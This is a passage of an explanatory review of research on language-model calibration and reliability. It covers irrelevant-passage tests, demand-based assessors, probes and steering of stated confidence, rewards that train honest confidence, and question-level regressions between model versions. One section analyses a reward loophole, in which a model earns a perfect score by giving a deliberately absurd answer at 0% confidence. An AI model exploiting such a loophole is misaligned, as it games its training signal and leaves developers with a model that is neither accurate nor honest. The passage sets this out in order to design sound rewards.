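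Kaltenbrunner also regretted that the study did not include o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had come out two weeks earlier. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid tried some of the published prompts on a preview of o1 and found that it did markedly better where GPT-4 had failed. He blamed the journal, which had received the paper in June 2023, for publishing results on models that were already out of date. The researchers list the lack of reasoning models among their limitations, and add that most of their volunteers were not experts.

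Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded to the question about newer models with examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". This shows that a reasoning model could still fail on a much easier version of a task it had solved. The o1 models also sometimes spent two minutes or more on the hardest questions before giving a wrong answer. Like Haya Coll, the researchers selected their examples, so neither set shows how often such errors occur.

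### An economics exam with irrelevant passages

A larger experiment in *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but measures difficulty differently. Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with a single correct answer, then made a second version of each by inserting a passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but doesn't affect the solution. The two versions are otherwise identical, so comparing them shows the passage's effect.

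He gave both versions to 38 models, with and without a request to explain the answer, and repeated each combination five times. Of the 45,600 planned replies, 45,402 could be marked. Another model did most of the marking, using the correct answers. A second model checked a sample and agreed on 97.6% of those replies.

The models solved 58.7% of the original problems. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it; the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference well within sampling error. The best models lost no less accuracy than the weakest. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the loss caused by the passage.

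The experiment shows that a model can solve one version of a problem and fail another that requires the same economics. A user who has seen it solve the first would have little reason to expect it to fail the second. Akimitsu tested no students, so the experiment can't show whether people would have lost as many marks.

Repeating the question and scoring the answers for self-consistency would have done little to reveal the problem either. On a scale where 1 means the same answer all five times, average consistency was about 0.87 with or without the passage. Models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent even as they became less accurate.

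### What the difficulty ratings can tell a user

The word "confident" in Akimitsu's title refers to difficulty ratings, not probabilities. In a separate conversation, he asked each model to rate a problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The passage lowered these ratings by an average of 0.18 points, although it made the problems harder in practice. The drop is small and not statistically significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.071$), so it is safer to conclude only that the models didn't rate the altered problems as harder.

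Comparing the ratings with accuracy on the original problems is a better test, and they matched poorly. The correlation was −0.185, so a straight-line relationship would account for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy (the correlation squared is 0.034). The next table sorts the problems into four groups by each model's own rating of the original version.

| Difficulty rating | Accuracy on original | Accuracy with passage | Loss (points) | Problems never solved in original form |
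|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The models could recognise the hardest group of problems, so a user would gain something by withholding those. Their difficulty ratings didn't help distinguish the first two groups. The models got a third of the problems they rated easiest wrong, so a user couldn't reach 90% accuracy by choosing problems with low ratings.

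The passage reduced accuracy most on problems that the models had rated easy. This is partly because a model that never solves the original problem can't do any worse with the passage, and such cases are most common in the hardest group. But the easiest group also lost a larger share of its correct answers, about 26% compared with 16% in the hardest. When Akimitsu excluded cases where the model had solved the original less than half the time, the estimated link between difficulty rating and lost accuracy fell by half and was no longer statistically significant, so the link is plausible but not firmly established.

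### Rating what a question demands

A single difficulty rating puts a long addition and a subtle logic puzzle on the same scale, even though a model may do well on one and badly on the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each question 18 ratings, one for each kind of demand it makes.

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. Each runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". In one classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

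The other two scales rate features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. One is how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. The other is volume. If a model gets each simple addition right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten in a set right only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.599$), even though no single addition is harder. The researchers also rate how easily someone could guess the answer, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

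The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings, and then tested 15 models on the questions. Plotting a model's accuracy against the level of each demand gives its ability on that scale, and the 18 abilities form its profile. In the researchers' illustration, which uses four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the model's second ability and its high third ability doesn't make up for that.

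This describes a jagged accuracy profile more exactly. If a model solves a question that people find very hard and fails one that they find easy, the two questions may make different demands. Larger models scored higher mainly on knowledge, while models that reason at length did better on logic, quantitative problems and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate program, an *assessor*, to estimate from the ratings alone how likely a given model was to answer a question correctly. It did better than programs that worked from the question's text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. A user could consult such an estimate instead of the model's stated confidence when deciding whether to rely on an answer.

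The method depends on the ratings, which also come from a language model. Zhou and colleagues found good agreement between its ratings and those of people, but questions with identical ratings can still differ in pass probability. The economics problems would be a demanding test. *Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, lists one for identifying relevant information. Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem should raise its rating on that scale. If it didn't, the assessor would predict the same accuracy for both versions and miss the 12-point loss.

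## Experiments inside the model and on its training

A model might state nearly the same confidence for every answer because it has no information about which answers are wrong, or because it has that information but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. Researchers can't tell which is true from the model's replies alone, so they have looked at the computations inside models and trained models to report their confidence.

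### Early tests of self-assessment

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they showed a model a question with one of its own answers and measured the probability it gave to the word "True". In another, they trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. This prediction, which they called P(IK) for "I know", estimates the pass probability.

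Both signals were useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. After training on trivia, P(IK) still partly predicted which arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions the model would get right, but it was poorly calibrated on them. To test whether P(IK) had learned only how hard questions are in general, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

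They also looked at models after *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to write replies that people rate highly. These models' probabilities for multiple-choice options seemed miscalibrated, but adjusting a single number, called the temperature, corrected most of the problem on several tests. The adjustment raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. With $T = 2$, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. Because this worked without changing the order of the options, the training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

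OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) also found that calibration got worse after *post-training*, the stages that follow pretraining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites that report to support its claim that standard reinforcement learning often worsens calibration.

### Reading one direction and steering another

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the missing information inside Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Their questions covered competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

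Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts something from them:

$$\hat\pi(q) = w \cdot h(q) + b.$$

Here $h(q)$ is the list of activations for question $q$. The researchers fit the probe by choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ using questions whose answers they have already marked. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and moving along it raises the prediction.

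Miao and Ungar had each model answer every question 50 times and fitted a probe to the share of correct answers, which estimates the pass probability. In Qwen, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a number. Both probes worked on new questions, but their directions were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

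This supports the view that accuracy and stated confidence are largely separate inside the model, with two qualifications. Two directions chosen at random in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the result shows a lack of connection but doesn't show that any mechanism keeps the two apart. The probes also used activations from different prompts, and when Miao and Ungar computed both directions from the confidence-only prompt, using differences between group averages, the similarity reached 0.26.

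A probe only reads activations. *Steering* changes them while the model is writing. To find the direction to push in, Miao and Ungar asked the same questions under 11 prompts that called for different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activations when the model stated less than 25% from the average when it stated more than 75%, then averaged these differences over all the questions. Since both sides of each subtraction involve the same question, its topic and difficulty cancel out. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of the resulting vector $v$ gives

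$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

On MATH, steering moved Llama's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on $\alpha$. A vector built from MATH questions also worked on the other three datasets, and vectors from the base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions. Steering affected Qwen less, moving its confidence on trivia only between 46% and 68%.

The last step combines the two tools. The probe estimates the pass probability before the model answers, and a table made from other questions gives the value of $\alpha$ that should make the model's stated confidence match that estimate. This pushes stated confidence down on questions where the model is overconfident and up where it is underconfident. The next table shows the results on MATH, with ECE in points.

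| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, which doesn't quite match their figures. On individual questions, the steered confidence differed from the observed pass probability by 9 to 12 points on average, compared with 20 to 40 before steering. That is close enough to separate questions a model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong, but too coarse to tell whether a question falls just above or just below a 90% target.

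Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Steering can change the stated number without changing the answers, which the model writes in a separate run. But the information about accuracy comes from the probe, which learned it from graded answers to similar questions. A probe fitted on one subject that also detected errors in another would be stronger evidence of self-knowledge. The calibration results come only from MATH, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

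### What a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested how far trained self-assessment carries over to new subjects. They used ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families, each small enough to run on one graphics processor. The multiple-choice questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and some came in four-option and ten-option versions. They used each topic for either training or testing, but not both, so a model might be trained on other branches of medicine and then tested on ophthalmology.

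Yax and colleagues had models answer without written reasoning and measured accuracy on each question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They then trained a probe, together with a small set of added weights, to predict that accuracy before the model answered. Before this training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this increase could come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of using the numbers the models wrote.

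To see what the probe had learned, Yax and colleagues also measured *output consistency*, which is how far a model concentrates its probability on one option. For $M$ options with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j}{\log M}.$$

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01.

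On the medical questions, Qwen3.5 9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of a blind guess, even though the model did worse than that on many questions because it repeatedly chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

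The difference seems to come from how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test set fell between categories the models had trained on, whereas the medical and scientific test topics were new. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across all 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from its nearest training questions, the more the prediction resembled consistency, with a moderate correlation of 0.49.

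Yax and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-knowledge. A model can detect how concentrated its own answers are for any question, and this skill appeared early in training. To learn how often it is right on a topic, the model needs examples from that topic, as an outside observer would. Miao and Ungar's probe could also need examples from each topic, since it was trained on mathematics questions and predicted accuracy on more of them.

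### Errors that a model repeats every time

Consistency can rule questions out of the reliable region, but it can't confirm that they belong there. Let $\kappa(q)$ be the share of a model's replies that give its most common answer to $q$. If a question has one correct answer, the pass probability $\pi(q)$ can't exceed $\kappa(q)$, so

$$R_t \subseteq \{\,q : \kappa(q) \ge t\,\}.$$

At a target of 90%, the larger set also contains every question to which the model gives the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten. Suppose a model always answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to each of another 10, and varies its answers to the remaining 20. It answers 80 questions consistently and gets 70 of them right, so the best confidence it can state for those 80 from consistency alone is 87.5%. That confidence would be calibrated, but it would be the same for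 the 70 questions the model always gets right and the 10 it always gets wrong.

An upgrade could make a model's answers less accurate without any warning to the user. If the old version always answered a question correctly and the new one always gives the same wrong answer, consistency is 1 for both versions. If confidence followed consistency, it would stay equally high.

Yax and colleagues suspect that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model, because a falsehood repeated in its training text can leave the same internal signal as a truth. They tested only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning. A model that reasons at length or looks up a source might catch a mistake that it would repeat if it answered immediately.

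Long answers may have a related weakness. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen3 models with those of a larger model. When a model made its first unsupported claim, the uncertainty in its own probabilities rose sharply, then fell by half within a single token, while its disagreement with the larger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. A detector that measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary gave scores 28% to 34% lower on later fabrications than on the first. One interpretation is that the model generates later text as if its invented claim were established. The larger model is only a stand-in for the truth, and these are token probabilities, not stated confidence.

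### Why a reward for correctness leaves out doubt

Developers train many reasoning models with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer, usually giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

Like binary grading, this reward ignores the stated confidence, so it does not train the model to state lower confidence when unsure. Guessing also still yields more reward on average than abstaining.

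Damani and colleagues at MIT showed how flat confidence can become under this reward when they trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. After training, the model was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that always stated 100% would get the same ECE and AUROC, since $1 - 0.63 = 0.37$ and flat confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC was only 0.54 before training, so the training removed a small amount of information from the model's stated confidence but did not create the problem.

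### A reward for the right answer and the right number

Damani and colleagues changed the reward by subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence $p$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one,

$$R = y - (p - y)^2.$$

A right answer at 90% earns $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$, and a wrong one at 90% earns $-0.81$. To find the best strategy, let $q$ be the answer's chance of being right. The expected squared error is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, as shown earlier for the Brier score, so the expected reward is

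$$q - (p-q)^2 - q(1-q) = q^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $p$ equals $q$, the true probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $q^2$, which grows with $q$, so the best choice is the answer most likely to be right. If a model's two candidate answers have a 60% and a 30% chance of being right, stating those probabilities gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming 100% confidence in the better answer would lower its expected reward from 0.36 to 0.20.

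The reward needs both terms, because with the squared error alone a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer at 0% confidence. Replacing the squared error with another proper scoring rule can bring this loophole back. If the penalty were logarithmic and had the same weight as correctness, a model that states its confidence accurately would earn more from an answer certain to be wrong than from any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed weight on correctness closes the loophole for the logarithmic penalty, because that penalty has no upper limit.

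Damani and colleagues had the model write its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally its confidence. A third of the HotpotQA training questions lacked both of the paragraphs needed for the answer and another third lacked one, so there was good reason for low confidence on those questions. They trained another model on 15,000 mathematics problems, then tested each model on questions similar to those in its training and on several other datasets.

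| Training | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, new reward | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| None | Six other datasets | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, new reward | Six other datasets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
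| Mathematics, correctness only | Mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics, new reward | Mathematics | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, new reward | Five other datasets | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On HotpotQA, whose questions resemble those in training, the new reward nearly removed the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also helped on other datasets, but an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still too large for a user to take the model's stated confidence at face value. AUROC improved as well, so the model didn't only lower its confidence everywhere. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question, the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

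The comparison slightly favours the new reward, because only the model trained with it stated its confidence during training. To separate the effect of analysing uncertainty from that of the training, Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty first. This lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the training.

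It isn't clear what this model learned to track on unfamiliar questions. Basing its confidence on the consistency of its own answers, as in Yax and colleagues' experiment, would be enough to raise AUROC on those questions, but it would miss the repeated errors.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the right-or-wrong label in the confidence reward with a signal based on entropy. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps Damani and colleagues' reward but also uses the confidence expressed during the reasoning.

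### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a larger loss of accuracy when a model was also trained to state honest confidence. They trained Qwen3 8B, with its long reasoning mode off, and tested it on five sets of competition mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, accuracy was 40.0% after training for correctness only and 32.8% after training with Damani and colleagues' reward.

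Ma and colleagues explain that improving accuracy can conflict with improving calibration during training. Right answers tend to come with somewhat higher confidence than wrong ones, so reinforcing right answers also raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lower confidence, and they prove that the two updates then conflict. This doesn't contradict the derivation above, which concerns the best final strategy, not how a model reaches it.

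Another possible cause is that the new reward encourages improvement less than the usual reward on hard problems and more on easy ones. Under the formula $q^2$, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, and raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The usual reward adds 0.10 in both cases. Consistent with this, when both models had to state their confidence, the new reward lowered accuracy on the two AIME sets, where the models got fewer than half the problems right, and raised it by 2 or 3 points on the three easier sets. But the AIME sets are small, and some training methods rescale rewards for each problem, which would weaken the effect.

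Ma and colleagues' own method splits each reply in two. Correctness alone trains the reasoning and the answer, and a separate reward trains only the tokens that state the confidence. The model writes eight replies to each problem, and the target for a reply's confidence is a mixture of the share of the eight that were right, $\bar r$, and the outcome $y$ of that one reply:

$$R_{\text{conf}} = -\bigl|\,p - (\lambda \bar r + (1-\lambda)\,y)\,\bigr|.$$

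The share $\bar r$ is a rough estimate of the pass probability, so this training is close to what *Position* proposed. The next table gives accuracy and ECE averaged over the five sets, and AUROC on the 2024 AIME.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Average accuracy | Average ECE | AUROC on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.674 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.556 |
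| Damani and colleagues' reward | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.823 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.914 |

Damani and colleagues' reward therefore lowers average accuracy by less than one point compared with the correctness-only model, if that model also has to state its confidence. Without that request, the correctness-only model reached 60.4%, and the loss looks closer to four points. Separate rewards avoided the loss in both comparisons. They also avoided it in programming, where average accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 51.4% for correctness only, and ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.175.

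The separate confidence reward has its own flaw, because absolute error doesn't always favour stating the real chance of being right. Suppose six of eight replies are right and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The target is 0.875 for a right reply and 0.375 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell its right replies from its wrong ones gets the highest average reward by always stating 87.5%, though its real chance of being right is 75%. Squared error with the same targets would make 75% the best choice. The measured calibration is good anyway, but the method lacks the guarantee that Damani and colleagues' reward has.

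### Whether reinforcement learning damages calibration

Training for correctness lowered ECE from 0.435 to 0.372 in Ma and colleagues' table, although they say it makes calibration worse. Accuracy rose by 11 points, which shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy for any overconfident model. AUROC fell over the same training, from 0.609 to 0.532 on average, so stated confidence became almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. ECE and AUROC also fell for token probabilities.

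They also report that a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities. Their formula adds up only the overconfident bins of ECE, so the result can't be larger than ECE, but the trained model's ECE is 0.248. The calculation must differ from the formula, so the fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm.

Damani and colleagues' results on unfamiliar datasets are also clearer evidence, because accuracy there hardly changed. After the model was trained on HotpotQA for correctness only, its accuracy on the other six datasets went from 53.3% to 53.9%, while its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The ECE most likely rose because the model became more confident without becoming much more accurate.

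Other kinds of post-training can have a similar effect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three related versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained to imitate good replies, and one trained further to favour the preferred reply in each of a set of pairs. The last version was much worse calibrated than the other two. The paper measures how the model's probability is divided among answers with different meanings, so the result doesn't cover the confidence the model states. The result fits the argument about rewards, since pretraining and imitation training use a proper scoring rule on the text and preference training doesn't.

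However, many reasoning models perform well, even though they have usually had a great deal of reinforcement learning. On LifeEval, for example, their confidence followed difficulty more closely than chat models' confidence did. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) attributes their better calibration to the long reasoning itself. Qwen3 was much better calibrated with its reasoning mode on than with it off. Ordinary models also improved, without new training, when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning.

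Both findings can be true. Training for correctness can make a model's stated confidence less informative, while reasoning at length before stating it gives the model more chances to detect a problem. Comparing a reasoning model with a chat model mixes the two effects. Ma and colleagues turned the long reasoning off, which may be one reason the harm from training is so clear in their results.

But reasoning doesn't always help. When Miao and Ungar asked models to solve a problem and rate their confidence in the same reply, the internal directions for accuracy and confidence became opposed, with a similarity of −0.63. Their models were small and not trained for long reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning may depend on whether a model checks its work or just commits to an answer. A direct test would compare the same model's AUROC and ECE before and after reinforcement learning, with and without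 long reasoning at each stage.

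## Old and new versions compared question by question

A new version of a model has usually been trained differently, which can change both which questions it gets right and its stated confidence. To find out whether an upgrade keeps the old version's reliable answers and adds new ones, researchers have to give both versions the same questions and compare the answers one by one.

### Counting flips

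On any question that both versions answer once, they can both be right, both be wrong, or differ. A change from right to wrong is a negative flip, as before, and a *positive flip* is the reverse. If $N$ questions include $N_+$ positive flips and $N_-$ negative ones, then

$$\text{new accuracy} - \text{old accuracy} = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N},$$

because the questions on which the versions agree cancel out. The change in accuracy therefore fixes the difference between the two kinds of flip but not the size of either.

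Sheng and Lu's *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* compares Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B on the same 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. The older model got 1,245 right, and the newer one got 365 of those wrong. Accuracy still rose by 2.1 points, or about 63 questions, so the newer model must have correctly answered about 428 questions that the older one got wrong. In total, nearly 800 answers changed between right and wrong.

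Published *negative flip rates* are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all the questions, which gives 12.2% for this upgrade. Sheng and Lu divide by the questions the old version got right, which gives 29.3%. Their rate is closer to what a user wants to know, which is the share of previously correct answers that are now wrong. But only the rate over all questions can be subtracted from the positive flip rate to give the change in accuracy.

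Yan and colleagues at Amazon trained the same image classifier twice on the same images, changing only the random starting values. Both copies had an accuracy of 78.3%, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore turn right answers into wrong ones on about 5.2% of images, with no gain in overall accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one still did this on 3% of images. So a model with a lower error rate can still fail on images the old one classified correctly, and some of these losses may be unrelated to what the developer meant to change.

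Training the new network to imitate the old one, especially on images the old one had classified correctly, reduced the flips. In one experiment, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% at almost the same error rate. According to Sheng and Lu, Xie and colleagues introduced the idea to language processing in 2021.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studies negative flips, where the old version was right and the new one is wrong, in language models that developers adapt to one task, such as summarising dialogues, by training a small set of added weights. Developers have to retrain these weights when the underlying model changes. *MUSCLE* trains them to follow the new model on words they already predict correctly and the old model on the rest. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for instance in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The paper also counts changes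 from one wrong answer to another, because a user may have learned to work around a familiar mistake, and cites Bansal and colleagues (2019) on the picture users form of a system's abilities.

### What a single answer can't show

All these counts use one answer per question from each version. For a language model with pass probabilities $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ on some question, and answers sampled independently, the chance of a negative flip is $\pi_{\text{old}}(1-\pi_{\text{new}})$. The chance of a positive flip minus the chance of a negative one is

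$$\pi_{\text{new}}(1-\pi_{\text{old}}) - \pi_{\text{old}}(1-\pi_{\text{new}}) = \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}}.$$

Comparing one answer per question from each version gives a fair estimate of the net change, but the separate counts of gains and losses can be badly wrong, since some questions flip by chance even when their pass probability stays the same. This comparison can also miss real losses. If a question's pass probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, a single pair of answers shows a negative flip (the old answer right, the new one wrong) only 38% of the time ($0.95 \times 0.40$).

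Some researchers avoid randomness in the answers by using *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This makes the answers repeatable, but it doesn't show how likely users are to get a right answer when answers are sampled. The alternative is to ask each version the same question many times and compare how often each is right.

### Three GPT versions, 50 answers to each question

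*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol question by question. It uses 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Each model answered each question 50 times, for a total of 135,000 replies. The settings were identical except for the model name, as they would be for a company that upgrades without rewriting its software.

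Xu and Wu counted a question as improved or worsened only if its share of right answers differed between the versions by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. They tested significance with Fisher's exact test and a correction meant to keep false positives to at most 5% of the differences it accepts. A question that went from 45 right answers out of 50 to 30 would count as worsened, but one that went from 45 to 38 would not, because the fall is only 14 points. They classified a question as practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 20 points of zero, and the rest as inconclusive.

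| Upgrade | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) | Improved | Worsened | Equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
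| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. In the six comparisons where accuracy rose, the new version did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. *Churn*, the share of questions whose results changed in either direction by more than sampling noise would explain, ranged from 12% to 24%.

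Sampling noise can't explain these changes. Xu and Wu pooled the 100 answers to each question from two versions, randomly reassigned them to the versions, and repeated the whole classification. In at least 95% of 1,000 such shuffles, no question counted as changed. Some entries in the table may still be false alarms, because the correction allows some when there are real changes to find, but they should make up no more than about one in 20 of the flagged questions. Lowering the minimum difference from 20 points to 10 raised churn by at most two points in any row, because few of the smaller differences were significant.

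The olympiad problems show that losses don't add up over a series of upgrades. Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on 15% of the problems, but worse than GPT-5.4 on only 5%. Many of the problems where Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 must therefore have been ones where GPT-5.5 had improved on GPT-5.4. Sol would have been a modest improvement for a user who skipped GPT-5.5, but a decline for one who had come to rely on it.

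On SuperGPQA, most of the improvement from GPT-5.4 to Sol came on questions labeled easy, where accuracy rose by 8.4 points, compared with 0.1 points on hard ones. The labels were a poor guide to GPT-5.4's accuracy, which was 64.0% on easy questions and 69.8% on medium ones, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. Results by subject rest on too few questions to be reliable. In law, for example, accuracy rose by 18 points, but on only six questions.

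The researchers collected all of GPT-5.4's answers first, then GPT-5.5's, then Sol's, between 30 July and 13 August 2026. This leaves a small doubt about the comparison, because any change to OpenAI's service during those two weeks would look like a difference between versions.

### A loss that depends on who is reading

IFBench has a strict marking scheme and a loose one, which applies the same checks after cleaning up some surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, accuracy fell by 3.9 points under strict marking and by 0.04 points under loose marking. Sol was worse at following the required format exactly, but on average hardly any worse at the rest of the task.

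Whether that is a real loss depends on the user. Software that expects a reply in an exact form will fail on a stray line, while a person may not notice it. Because the near-zero figure is an average, some prompts may also have become worse under loose marking, with others improving enough to offset them. The table doesn't show whether this happened, since its shares of improved and worsened prompts use strict marking only.

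### How far the GPT results carry over

Xu and Wu chose the benchmarks in the table because change is easy to see on them. They tested 30 questions from each of 11 candidates and measured the share that at least one of the three models got right between 10% and 90% of the time. They required a share of at least 35% and took the best candidate of each type. SuperGPQA reached 43%, IFBench 57% and Omni-MATH 70%. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of science questions, reached only 27%, and MMLU-Pro only 7%.

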